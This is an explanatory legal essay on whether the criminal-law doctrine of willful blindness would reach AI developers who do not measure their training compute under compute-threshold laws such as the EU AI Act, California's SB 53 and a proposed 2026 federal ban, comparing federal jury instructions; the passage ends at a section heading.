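# Willful blindness and AI developers who do not measure their training compute

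## Training compute, legal thresholds and the mental states of criminal law

Willful blindness is a doctrine of American criminal law under which a jury may treat people as knowing a fact that they strongly suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. A typical defendant is a drug courier who never looks inside the suitcase. In the last few years, governments have started to write rules for artificial intelligence that depend on how much computation went into making a model, and one bill introduced in Congress in 2026 would make violating such a rule punishable by prison. If an offence of this kind requires knowledge, a developer has an obvious reason not to measure its computation, or to underestimate it on purpose. Whether the doctrine would apply to that developer depends partly on engineering (how computation is measured and how far off an honest estimate can be) and partly on what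 criminal law means by "knowing" something.

### How developers count operations

A language model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the model's predictions improve. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP ("floating-point" is the format in which computers store numbers with a fractional part). Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. The relevant law defines which operations count, though developers can dispute borderline cases. A machine doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform 10^26 operations.

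Nobody tallies the operations one at a time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, present two ways of estimating the total, one from the hardware and one from the model. The hardware estimate is:

training compute = chips × time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Three of these terms are easy to find. The number of chips is on an invoice or rental contract, the run's start and end dates give the time, and the manufacturer's specification sheet lists the peak speed for a stated number format, since chips run faster on less precise numbers. Utilisation is harder to find. It is the share of the theoretical peak that the run achieves, and it falls well short of 100% because chips sit idle while they wait for data from memory or for other chips, and when something breaks. Large training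 runs often achieve between 30% and 50%.

The model-based estimate needs no information about chips at all:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a chunk of text, on average a bit shorter than an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. The rule is an approximation for the common kind of language model that uses every parameter for every token. For a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the engineer has to count only the active ones.

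Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a useful worked example because the company published the inputs. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported using 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the first formula gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% higher. The two estimates won't always be this close. The methods usually agree within a factor of two, which is adequate for a researcher plotting trends but less adequate for a prosecutor who has to show that a total was above or below a threshold.

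The methods also overlap. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the measured number of tokens the cluster processes each second by six times the parameter count, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. So a firm that hasn't calculated its utilisation may still have all the numbers it needs to do so.

Legislators chose a compute threshold knowing that training compute is only a proxy for capability. Erben and colleagues give four reasons to use it: models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, developers can estimate the figure before development starts, outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks cost, so the rules fall mostly on well-funded firms. They concede that the link with capability has weakened, since developers now improve models by letting them reason for longer when used and by training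 them on data that other models generate. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also call training compute an imperfect proxy, but describe it as "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". At least in Europe, a developer who claims that the figure was too hard to calculate will have to answer that statement.

### What the thresholds trigger

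A compute threshold is a number of operations above which a legal duty, presumption or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act has the lowest of the prominent ones. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so that it poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. (The guidelines use a much lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that something is a general-purpose model in the first place.)

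Under the EU scheme, a provider must give notice within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it "becomes known" that it will. Although the second trigger depends on knowledge, the Commission may fine a provider for negligent infringements as well as intentional ones, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also expects providers to estimate and monitor their compute as they go. Erben and colleagues propose requiring notice earlier, when a developer commits the resources for the main training run, but they add that regulators need to clarify how certain a provider must be that its model will meet the threshold. An EU regulator facing a firm that never calculated its compute has little need for a doctrine that treats willful blindness as knowledge, because negligence is enough for a fine.

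Most American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. That figure entered federal policy in October 2023, when an executive order by President Biden required companies to report such training runs to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a broad safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have applied to models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A year later he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and counts later fine-tuning along with the original run. It covers developers that have used that much computing or intend to use it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

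New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to be closer to California's law. The amended version also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and carries civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states let developers train models of any size without permission, but penalize those that don't publish and report what the law requires.

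A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines an "advanced" system by the same 10^26 figure and would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition for Congress to approve. Congress has not passed it. Some federal statutes do attach criminal penalties to uses of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025 and listed in the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent, regardless of how much computing was used to make them.

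No enacted law in the United States or the European Union currently makes it a crime to train a model above a compute threshold without a licence. For now, willful blindness is a question for legislative drafters, and courts would face it only if a bill creating such an offence passed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 comes nearest. It would permanently ban "superintelligence" and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has rules in place. Firms would then submit plans to the department before developing a model and obtain its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would in effect license companies that build or sell advanced AI, because they would also need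 a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

The bill uses a compute threshold for only some of its restrictions. Stan reports that the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is the EU's threshold rather than California's. The pause and the later charter depend on that threshold, while the permanent ban depends on what a system can do. The ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems capable of disempowering humanity. The bill also prohibits systems with any of several "precursor" traits, including the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. A firm could violate these capability-based provisions with a small model, even if it kept accurate records of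 its compute.

In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for entities. They compare the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes more cautiously that violations could bring up to 20 years "in some cases", and considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

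The one-page summary does not specify the required mental state, which matters most here. It refers to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. Those words suggest intention, but a summary is a poor guide to the elements of a crime. Del Schlangen, in a hostile but fairly close reading of the bill for Reason, a libertarian magazine, writes that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. If that reading holds for the pause, the sponsors have largely removed the problem of developers who do not measure their training compute. A prosecutor would need to show that the people in charge saw a substantial risk of passing 10^25 and went ahead without justification, but would not need to prove that they knew or that their avoidance amounted to knowing.

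A legislator might still prefer an offence that requires knowledge. Twenty years is a long sentence for taking a risk about training compute when two respectable methods of estimating it can differ by a factor of two, and it is more conventional to reserve a grave new crime for people who knew what they were doing. But requiring knowledge creates a gap in the law for developers who do not measure their compute.

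### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

American lawyers usually sort guilty mental states into four grades, following the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute published the Code in 1962 as a template, and many states have borrowed from it. Congress never enacted it, but federal judges regularly use its vocabulary.

Purpose is the most culpable mental state in criminal law. A person acts purposely when they aim at the forbidden result. An example is a founder who promises investors a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and orders enough chips to train it.

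In criminal law, a person knows a fact if they are aware of it or practically certain of it, whether or not they want it to be true. A head of training who doesn't care about the threshold, but sees a dashboard reading of 1.2 × 10^26 and lets the run continue, has knowledge but not purpose.

Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a planned training run will exceed the legal compute threshold. Checking would take an afternoon, but the launch date is close, and the engineer starts the run without checking. The engineer does not know that the run will exceed the threshold, and thinks it probably will not, but is still at fault for seeing the risk and taking it without good reason.

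Negligence is failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. A team is negligent if it triples the size of its cluster, copies last year's compute estimate into this year's planning document, and never thinks about the matter again. Nobody on the team has a guilty thought, but a careful team would have recalculated the estimate.

Negligence becomes recklessness when a person notices the risk. Reckless and knowing people are both aware of something, but they differ in how sure they are. Willful blindness, which consists of believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation, falls between recklessness and knowledge, and courts treat it as a substitute for knowledge. The recurring worry is that a jury, told it may convict someone who did not strictly know, will also convict people who were only reckless or negligent. These could include an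 engineer who suspected a one-in-three chance that a training run exceeded the legal threshold, or even a team that copied last year's compute figure without noticing the risk.

Willful blindness matters only if the law requires a developer to know that its training run crossed the compute threshold. A statute can use the word "knowingly" and still leave open which facts the defendant has to know. American courts generally presume that the word applies to every fact that makes the conduct criminal. In Flores-Figueroa v. United States (2009), the Supreme Court held that a man who used false identity papers was guilty of aggravated identity theft only if he knew that the numbers on them belonged to a real person. Courts do not always extend this presumption to numerical thresholds. Federal drug sentences rise steeply with the weight of the drugs, and the courts of appeals have generally not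 required prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the weight. The analogy seems weak where a compute threshold separates a crime from lawful business, because drug dealing is illegal at any weight, but a court might still read the threshold the same way.

### The example run

Congress has not made it a crime to knowingly train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence, but the later steps of the argument assume that it has. They also assume that the statute clearly requires the defendant to know that the training used more than 10^26 operations, not just that it took place.

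A firm without a licence trains a model on 40,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second (the H100's figure again), for 75 days. It keeps no record of utilisation. Seventy-five days is 6.48 million seconds, so the chips could have performed at most

40,000 × 6,480,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 2.56 × 10^26 operations

if they had run at full speed throughout. They did not, and everything depends on how far short they fell.

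| Utilisation | Total operations | Against the 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 23% under |
| 35% | 9.0 × 10^25 | 10% under |
| 39% | 1.00 × 10^26 | almost exactly on it |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10^26 | about 3% over |
| 45% | 1.15 × 10^26 | 15% over |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10^26 | 28% over |

At 40% utilisation, the run crosses the threshold on its seventy-fourth day. Had the firm stopped two days early, it would have committed no crime. The ordinary range of utilisation, from 30% to 50%, straddles the threshold, so someone who knew only the number of chips, the dates and the specification sheet could honestly say that the total might fall on either side. This example is deliberately hard. Under a 10^25 threshold, like the one in the Sanders and Casar bill, the same run would exceed the limit at any utilisation above 4%, and hardly anyone who understood the hardware could claim to be in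 doubt.

Before turning to anyone's state of mind, the government must prove the compute total beyond reasonable doubt, because the total is itself an element of the offence. Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge of a fact, but the government must still prove the fact. With a margin of 3% and no utilisation records, the defence will argue that the true utilisation was 38%, and that argument alone might win the case. Suppose, however, that an expert reconstructs the run from the parameter count, the number of training tokens and any surviving logs, and satisfies the jury that the total was 1.03 × 10^26.

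The remaining question is what the people who ran the training believed, and the facts so far fit all four mental states. The firm may have sized the cluster in order to pass 10^26. Its chief engineer may have done the sum on a whiteboard and wiped it off. Managers may have thought the total could go either way and continued, or nobody may have thought about the threshold. The facts also fit innocence, if the engineers had good reason to expect 30%. The missing record doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so a prosecutor seeking a conviction for a knowing offence will need evidence that does.

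## The willful-blindness test and the instructions juries receive

In the example run, a prosecutor has to persuade jurors that someone at the firm knew the total had passed 10^26 operations, although the firm never measured it. How hard that is depends on how the judge defines "knowingly" for the jurors. Congress has never added a general definition of the word to the federal criminal code, so judges developed the doctrine of willful blindness over more than a century. Their versions differ in ways that would matter to a developer.

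### Early cases and the Model Penal Code

English courts recognised willful blindness around 1860, and an American federal judge was using the idea by 1882. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to it in 1899, in *Spurr v. United States*. Spurr was president of a Nashville bank that failed in March 1893. In the months before the failure, he certified four cheques, totalling $95,641.95, for a firm of cotton traders whose account was overdrawn. By certifying a cheque, a bank officer vouches that the money is there. Certifying a cheque without funds behind it was unlawful, and doing so "wilfully" was a crime. Spurr argued that he had asked the cashier or the exchange clerk every time, and that they had assured him the account was good. There was evidence that the cashier had been lying to him.

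In Spurr, Chief Justice Fuller wrote that jurors may presume an "evil design" if a bank officer "purposely keeps himself in ignorance" of whether the customer has the money, or is "grossly indifferent to his duty" to find out. Gross indifference to a duty seems much closer to recklessness, or even serious negligence, than to knowledge. When the Supreme Court cited Spurr in 2011 as a precursor to the modern doctrine, it quoted the words about purposeful ignorance and left out the words about indifference.

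The Court overturned the conviction because of how the trial judge answered a question from the jury, so Fuller's sentence also didn't decide the case. The jury had asked for the law on certifying cheques, and the judge read out the section that made it unlawful without explaining that only a wilful violation was criminal. Spurr is therefore fairly weak authority for prosecutors. Its facts are more useful to the defence, because a head of training who asks the infrastructure team for the compute total and honestly relies on a false answer is in Spurr's position.

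The Model Penal Code turned the idea into a definition. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The definition depends on what the person believes and doesn't require them to have avoided learning the truth. An engineer who thinks the run has very probably passed 10^26 and carries on therefore counts as knowing, even if they never dodged a report or switched off a counter. Federal courts aren't bound by the Code, but the U.S. Supreme Court used this definition in drug cases in 1969 and 1970, as a guide to whether Congress could let juries presume knowledge from other facts. Lower courts then adopted it.

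One of them was the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). In a Tijuana bar, a stranger who gave his name as Ray offered to sell marijuana to Jewell and a friend, and offered $100 to drive a car north across the border. The friend refused. Jewell checked the glove compartment, the trunk and under the front seat, and found nothing. He also noticed a secret compartment but didn't open it. It held 110 pounds of marijuana.

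The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the drugs, provided that his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Nine of the thirteen appeals judges upheld that instruction. Judge Browning, writing for them, argued that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of, so someone can act knowingly while aware only of a high probability. He also thought deliberate ignorance was as blameworthy as knowledge, and he worried that many drug couriers could truthfully swear that they had no positive knowledge of their load. If the law required positive knowledge, a jury could convict those couriers only by wrongly disbelieving them or by ignoring the law.

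Browning presented the rule as narrow, quoting the English scholar Glanville Williams's view that a court should find willful blindness only where "it can almost be said that the defendant actually knew". But his reasoning relied on the Code's high-probability test, and the trial judge had not mentioned "high probability" to Jewell's jury or told them to acquit if Jewell actually believed the car contained no drugs. Judge Anthony Kennedy dissented partly because of those omissions, and the Ninth Circuit's later model instructions contain both clauses.

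### The copied deep fryer

The modern test comes from Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2011. SEB, a French company, had invented a deep fryer that stayed cool on the outside because a ring kept an air gap between the metal pot and the plastic housing. It obtained a U.S. patent in 1991 and sold the fryer very successfully in the United States under its T-Fal brand.

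In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB, asked a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for sale outside the United States, so it carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether it was free to sell its design, but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent. In August he wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found, and Pentalpha began shipping that month.

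SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the lawsuit in April. Pentalpha kept selling the product and began supplying two other American retailers. After settling with Sunbeam, SEB sued Pentalpha. One of its claims was that Pentalpha had induced others to infringe its patent by encouraging American companies to sell a product they had no right to sell. A jury found for SEB. On appeal, Pentalpha argued that it could not have induced infringement before April 1998, because it had not known the patent existed.

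The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that specialises in patents, accepted that there was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of SEB's patent before that date. It still upheld the verdict, reasoning that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. The judges said that such disregard was a form of actual knowledge.

The Supreme Court first held that inducement requires knowledge. The statute does not say whether it does, and the Court relied largely on a 1964 decision that had read a knowledge requirement into a closely related provision. Justice Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, then rejected the Federal Circuit's standard as too loose in two ways. The standard let a court find knowledge when there was merely a "known risk" of infringement, and it required only "deliberate indifference" to that risk, not an active effort to avoid knowing.

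In its place Alito set out two requirements, which he drew from the criminal decisions of the appeals courts:

1. The defendant must "subjectively believe" that the fact is highly probable.
2. The defendant must take "deliberate actions" to keep from learning it.

The willful-blindness test has a belief element and an avoidance element. Alito wrote that they give the doctrine a limited scope that "surpasses recklessness and negligence". He relied on the Model Penal Code's definitions of those two lesser states.

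The engineer who saw a one-in-three chance that a training run would pass the threshold, and started it without checking, was aware of a risk and deliberately indifferent to it. That would count as knowledge under the Federal Circuit's standard. It would not under the Supreme Court's, because one in three is hard to describe as a high probability, whatever the exact cut-off, and the engineer took no active step to avoid finding out.

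Pentalpha still lost, because Alito thought a jury could easily have found both elements from the evidence. Pentalpha had researched the market and knew that SEB's fryer was selling well, and it would hardly have copied the working parts unless it thought the technology was advanced and valuable. This supported the belief element, since a company that believes this about a successful product has reason to believe that somebody has patented it. For the avoidance element, the Court pointed to Pentalpha's decision to copy an overseas model. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many American patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer was more damaging, because Alito could imagine no motive for it except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When Sham was asked at trial whether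 the lawyer would have done better with the missing information, he replied only that patent searches are not easy and that he hires lawyers to do them for that reason.

The closest equivalent to Sham's conduct would be for a developer to commission an outside estimate of its training compute and withhold the logs that would show the estimate was too low. A firm that merely kept no utilisation record has done much less.

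The result is weaker evidence about the two-part test than it looks, because Pentalpha's jury never heard the test. The trial judge had used a standard of what the company "knew or should have known", which covers negligence. Pentalpha had not challenged that instruction in the Federal Circuit, so the Supreme Court refused to consider the objection. The justices read the evidence in SEB's favour and decided only that a properly instructed jury could have found for SEB. It was also a civil case, in which SEB did not have to prove anything beyond reasonable doubt, and the same evidence might not have been enough to send Sham to prison.

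The Court borrowed willful blindness from criminal law and saw "no reason why the doctrine should not apply" in a patent suit. The decision may have affected criminal law more than patent law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* noted a few months later that the Court had never before held that proof of willful blindness can stand in for actual knowledge, and that the holding could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Justice Kennedy, who had dissented in Jewell as an appeals judge, was the only dissenter here and objected that the Court had not heard from criminal defence lawyers.

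Alito's claim that the appeals courts "all appear to agree" on the two elements also somewhat overstated their agreement. His own footnote collects their formulas and lists the District of Columbia's court as one that may not accept the doctrine at all. One formula, from the Seventh Circuit, was "strong suspicion of wrongdoing coupled with active indifference to the truth". The Eighth Circuit spoke of a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate". Neither clearly requires a deliberate action. Global-Tech left open whether courts would tighten these formulas or treat them as already requiring the two elements, and the circuits have since disagreed.

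### Three instructions compared

Jurors learn the willful-blindness test from the judge's instructions, not from Supreme Court opinions. Judges usually adapt these instructions from a model that a committee in their circuit has drafted. The three instructions below come from the circuits that include California, New York and Illinois.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on *Deliberate Ignorance*, now numbered 4.9, was last revised in March 2024. Jurors may find that the defendant acted knowingly if they find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided learning the truth. They may not do so if the defendant actually believed the opposite, or was simply negligent, careless or foolish. A footnote in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Hong* (2019) shows that the 2014 version had a shorter list, which excluded only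 a defendant who was "simply careless".

Lawyers in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, call the doctrine conscious avoidance. *United States v. Diakhoumpa*, from 2017, reproduces an instruction that a Manhattan trial judge gave in the case of a Bronx shopkeeper accused of importing counterfeit designer goods. The instruction closely follows *Global-Tech*, requiring jurors to conclude that the shopkeeper "subjectively believed" there was a high probability of the fact and took "deliberate identifiable actions" to avoid learning it. But the judge left out the clause about actual contrary belief. Prosecutors conceded the mistake, and the appeals court called it a "critical error" but upheld the conviction because the evidence of the man's actual knowledge was overwhelming. Customs had sent him fourteen notices, some of which he had opened, and he had signed a letter acknowledging that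 the goods were fake.

Some instructions in that circuit follow the Supreme Court less closely. In United States v. Fofanah, a 2014 appeal about stolen cars loaded into shipping containers, the Second Circuit quoted a trial judge who had asked whether the defendant "intentionally avoided confirming" the fact, which a person can do by taking no action.

The Seventh Circuit's version is known as the ostrich instruction. Under the 2023 edition of the circuit's *Criminal Jury Instructions*, the jury must find that the defendant "believed it was highly probable" that the fact was true and "took deliberate action" to avoid learning it. The older text, in the circuit's 2015 case *United States v. David Pierotti*, required only that the defendant had a "strong suspicion" and "deliberately avoided the truth". The new wording has no separate clause on defendants who actually believed the fact was false.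 Unlike the other two instructions, it bars jurors from convicting a defendant who merely "failed to make an effort to discover the truth".

| What jurors hear | Ninth Circuit, 4.9 | *United States v. Diakhoumpa* | Seventh Circuit, 4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | "aware of a high probability" | "subjectively believed" in a high probability | "believed it was highly probable" |
| Avoidance | "deliberately avoided learning the truth" | "deliberate identifiable actions" | "deliberate action" |
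| Acquit if the defendant actually believed the opposite | Yes | Left out, in error | Not stated |
| Carelessness is not enough | "negligent, careless, or foolish" | "negligent, foolish, or mistaken" | "mistaken or careless" |
| Failing to look is not enough | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |
| Recklessness is not enough | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The last two rows matter most for a developer that did not measure. Suppose the chief engineer believes that the run will very probably pass 10^26 and has all the numbers needed to check, but never multiplies them together. In Chicago, the judge would tell jurors that failing to make an effort is not knowledge, so the prosecutor would have to find something the engineer did. In San Francisco, jurors would hear only that the engineer must have "deliberately avoided learning the truth", and some would surely think that not doing the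 calculation qualifies. On wording alone, the Chicago instruction is more favorable to the engineer, but many of the largest American AI developers have their headquarters in the San Francisco area.

None of the three instructions contains the word "reckless". Alito said that willful blindness must surpass recklessness, and the judges who drafted the instructions agree, but jurors learn only that carelessness is not enough. If jurors think an engineer was much worse than careless because he saw a serious risk and took it, only the belief and avoidance elements protect him, and jurors have to apply those elements strictly without being told why.

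The clause about contrary belief would help a different kind of defendant, such as an engineer on the example run who had seen the firm's previous cluster achieve 32% utilisation and concluded that this run would end near 8.2 × 10^25. If jurors accept that account, they should acquit under any of the three instructions, since the engineer did not think it highly probable that the run was over the threshold. The Ninth Circuit's instruction makes this explicit, but jurors elsewhere have to work it out from the belief element while the prosecutor tells them how easy the calculation would have been.

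The two circuits' model instructions have brackets where the judge fills in the fact, with examples such as drugs in a suitcase. In a compute case, the judge should write that the run used more than 10^26 operations. If the judge instead wrote that the run was "subject to licensing" or "extremely large", the jury could convict someone who believed only that the model was big.

### When a judge may give the instruction

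Prosecutors have to ask for a willful-blindness instruction, and the trial judge decides whether the evidence justifies one. The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car from Nogales to Tucson when border agents stopped her at a checkpoint. One agent noticed a strong smell of perfume, and in the trunk they found 349.2 pounds of marijuana packed in dryer sheets. Heredia had noticed a detergent smell before she set off and had not believed her aunt's story about spilled fabric softener. Her mother, who was in the car, was nervous and carrying a lot of cash, although she had no job. Heredia admitted that she had come to suspect drugs, but said this happened only after she had passed the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to pull over.

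In United States v. Heredia, the defendant argued that jurors should also have to find that she had stayed ignorant in order to have a defence if caught. Some earlier decisions, in the Ninth Circuit and elsewhere, had required this motive. The Ninth Circuit held that it is enough for a defendant to have believed a fact was highly probable and to have deliberately avoided learning the truth. Judge Kozinski reasoned that the word "deliberately" already protects people who fail to investigate because of danger or coercion, since they have not deliberately chosen ignorance. The ruling removes a defence that might otherwise have been useful to developers. An executive who cancelled the compute report to save money, with no thought of a future trial, could still meet the Ninth Circuit's test if they believed the run was very probably over the threshold and deliberately avoided finding out.

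Heredia also settled how a trial judge should decide which instructions to give. If the evidence could support a finding of actual knowledge, the judge instructs the jury on actual knowledge. The judge then assumes that the jury has rejected that theory and asks whether it could still rationally find willful blindness on the remaining evidence. If it could, the judge may give both instructions, even though a person cannot both know a fact and be blind to it. The jury in Heredia, for example, could have believed that the defendant didn't know about the drugs but disbelieved her about when she became suspicious. Appeals judges reverse a decision to give the willful-blindness instruction only for abuse of discretion, a lenient standard, and a trial judge may still refuse to give it if it seems likely to confuse the jury.

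The Seventh Circuit's commentary is stricter on one point. Its committee advises against giving the instruction when the evidence leaves jurors a "binary choice" between a defendant who knew and one who did not. The instruction requires evidence of behaviour that jurors could reasonably interpret as meant to avoid confirming a suspicion. Evidence that a reasonable person would have been suspicious is not enough.

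Under these rules, whether the jury should receive an ostrich instruction about the example run depends on what the developer's staff believed and did. If the chief engineer calculated the total on a whiteboard and erased it, that is evidence of actual knowledge, and a Seventh Circuit judge should refuse the instruction if there is no other evidence. If managers honestly thought the total could fall on either side of the threshold, the belief element fails, and so does the request for an instruction. The instruction is also unwarranted if nobody thought about the threshold. It is appropriate if an engineer told a manager that the run was very likely to end above 10^26 and the manager ordered the team to stop recording utilisation. A prosecutor would need an email or a witness to show that this happened.

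Some courts accept weaker evidence of deliberate action. In United States v. Purvis, a recent appeal about a borrower who spent loan proceeds on personal expenses, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a deliberate-ignorance instruction. It agreed with prosecutors that the borrower's statements to investigators showed he was aware of the restrictions, and that his cursory reading of the loan agreement was enough evidence of willful blindness to justify the instruction. By the same reasoning, a court might give the instruction in the trial of an executive who skimmed a compute report and stopped before the page with the total.

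The decision in Hong shows why a mistake in the instruction often makes no difference. Simon Hong ran massage and acupuncture clinics. Physical therapy companies received his patients' details and billed Medicare for therapy the patients had not received. The Ninth Circuit noted that a deliberate-ignorance instruction is relevant only if the jury rejects the evidence of actual knowledge. Hong had admitted on tape that he knew Medicare could not be billed for massage or acupuncture, so the judges saw no need to decide whether the instruction was a mistake. Diakhoumpa lost his appeal for much the same reason.

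That reasoning would be much harder to apply to a developer that never measured its training compute. If the firm had no total, dashboard or surviving calculation, there would probably be little evidence of actual knowledge, and the verdict might well depend on willful blindness. An appeals court could not then easily call a wrong instruction harmless, so the differences in the table could decide the outcome. They have had little effect in cases with taped admissions.

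### The Ninth Circuit's wording after Global-Tech

The Ninth Circuit's instruction is based on language from Jewell, which predates Global-Tech by 35 years. It uses "aware of" where the Supreme Court used "subjectively believe", and "deliberately avoided" the truth where the Court required "deliberate actions". The second difference looks more serious, because Justice Alito's opinion in Global-Tech faulted the Federal Circuit for not requiring active efforts.

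Arturo Cardoza, convicted of importing fentanyl, argued that the instruction departs from *Global-Tech* and misstates the law. Three Ninth Circuit judges rejected the argument in *United States v. Cardoza* (2024). Cardoza's lawyers had objected at trial to giving any such instruction but had expressly approved its wording, so he had to show an obvious error. The judges found none because the full court had approved nearly identical wording in *Heredia*. They added that the argument was unpersuasive in any case, citing *United States v. Yi* (2013), in which the court approved the model instruction after *Global-Tech*, and a 2017 decision in which it rejected the claim that the instruction dilutes the required mental state.

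This is not a very satisfying answer on the merits. The panel did not compare the two texts or explain where a jury would find a requirement of active effort in the words "deliberately avoided". In Yi, the court relied on its statement in Heredia, written four years before Global-Tech, that it was confident jurors would not import ideas of recklessness or negligence on which nobody had instructed them. Cardoza is unpublished and sets no precedent, but Yi and the 2017 decision do. A trial judge in San Francisco has to follow them unless the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court changes the rule.

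The *Heredia* court's confidence about jurors also depends on their not being told about recklessness, and sometimes they are. In *United States v. Surgery Center Management, LLC* (2025), a large health-insurance fraud case, the trial judge gave a deliberate-ignorance instruction and also told jurors that they could find knowledge and intent to defraud from "reckless indifference" to the truth, without defining recklessness. The Ninth Circuit assumed that this might have been wrong but found it harmless, because the evidence of actual knowledge was again overwhelming. It also held that the instructions had not altered the charges, since they concerned only how the mental element could be proved. So prosecutors who charge a developer with knowingly exceeding a threshold probably don't have to mention willful blindness in the indictment.

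The appeals courts have shown little interest in tightening the doctrine since then. After argument in December 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld a willful-blindness instruction in the case of Jermaine Eggleston, who was convicted of possessing fentanyl with intent to distribute it. On 1 July 2026, the Ninth Circuit (2026) did the same in the case of a defendant named Katz, who was charged with conspiracy and filing false currency transaction reports. Businesses must file those reports for cash transactions above $10,000, so courts already apply the doctrine in prosecutions over reporting duties that depend on a numerical threshold. The comparison with training compute is limited, though, because Katz was charged with filing false reports, and counting cash takes no technical expertise.

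The Seventh Circuit, with its stricter text, also affirmed in a case about healthcare fraud at a chiropractic business, decided on 27 August 2026 and summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Musselman* (2026). According to law.co, a legal website, Musselman argued that the evidence pointed only to direct knowledge or to negligence (the "binary choice" objection), and the court disagreed. In a Fourth Circuit case, the lawyer for defendants convicted over transported firearms asked the Supreme Court in February to decide whether a willful-blindness instruction, combined with instructions on conspiracy and on aiding and abetting, had unconstitutionally lowered the standard of proof (Wagner, 2026).

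Pentalpha, Diakhoumpa, Hong and Cardoza all failed to make the right objection at the right time, which weakened each one's appeal. A developer's lawyers in California should therefore propose the Seventh Circuit's wording to the trial judge before the jury begins deliberating, ask for a sentence saying that recklessness is not enough, and object specifically if the judge refuses.

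## Deciding whether the developer believed it was over the threshold

Whatever wording the judge chooses, the prosecutor in the example has to prove what somebody at the firm believed about the run's total compute. Defendants seldom admit such a belief, so most of the evidence will be records the firm made for other reasons, such as buying chips and keeping to a budget. A large training run produces many of these records, and the ones made closer to the launch are more informative.

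### Six points at which knowledge grows

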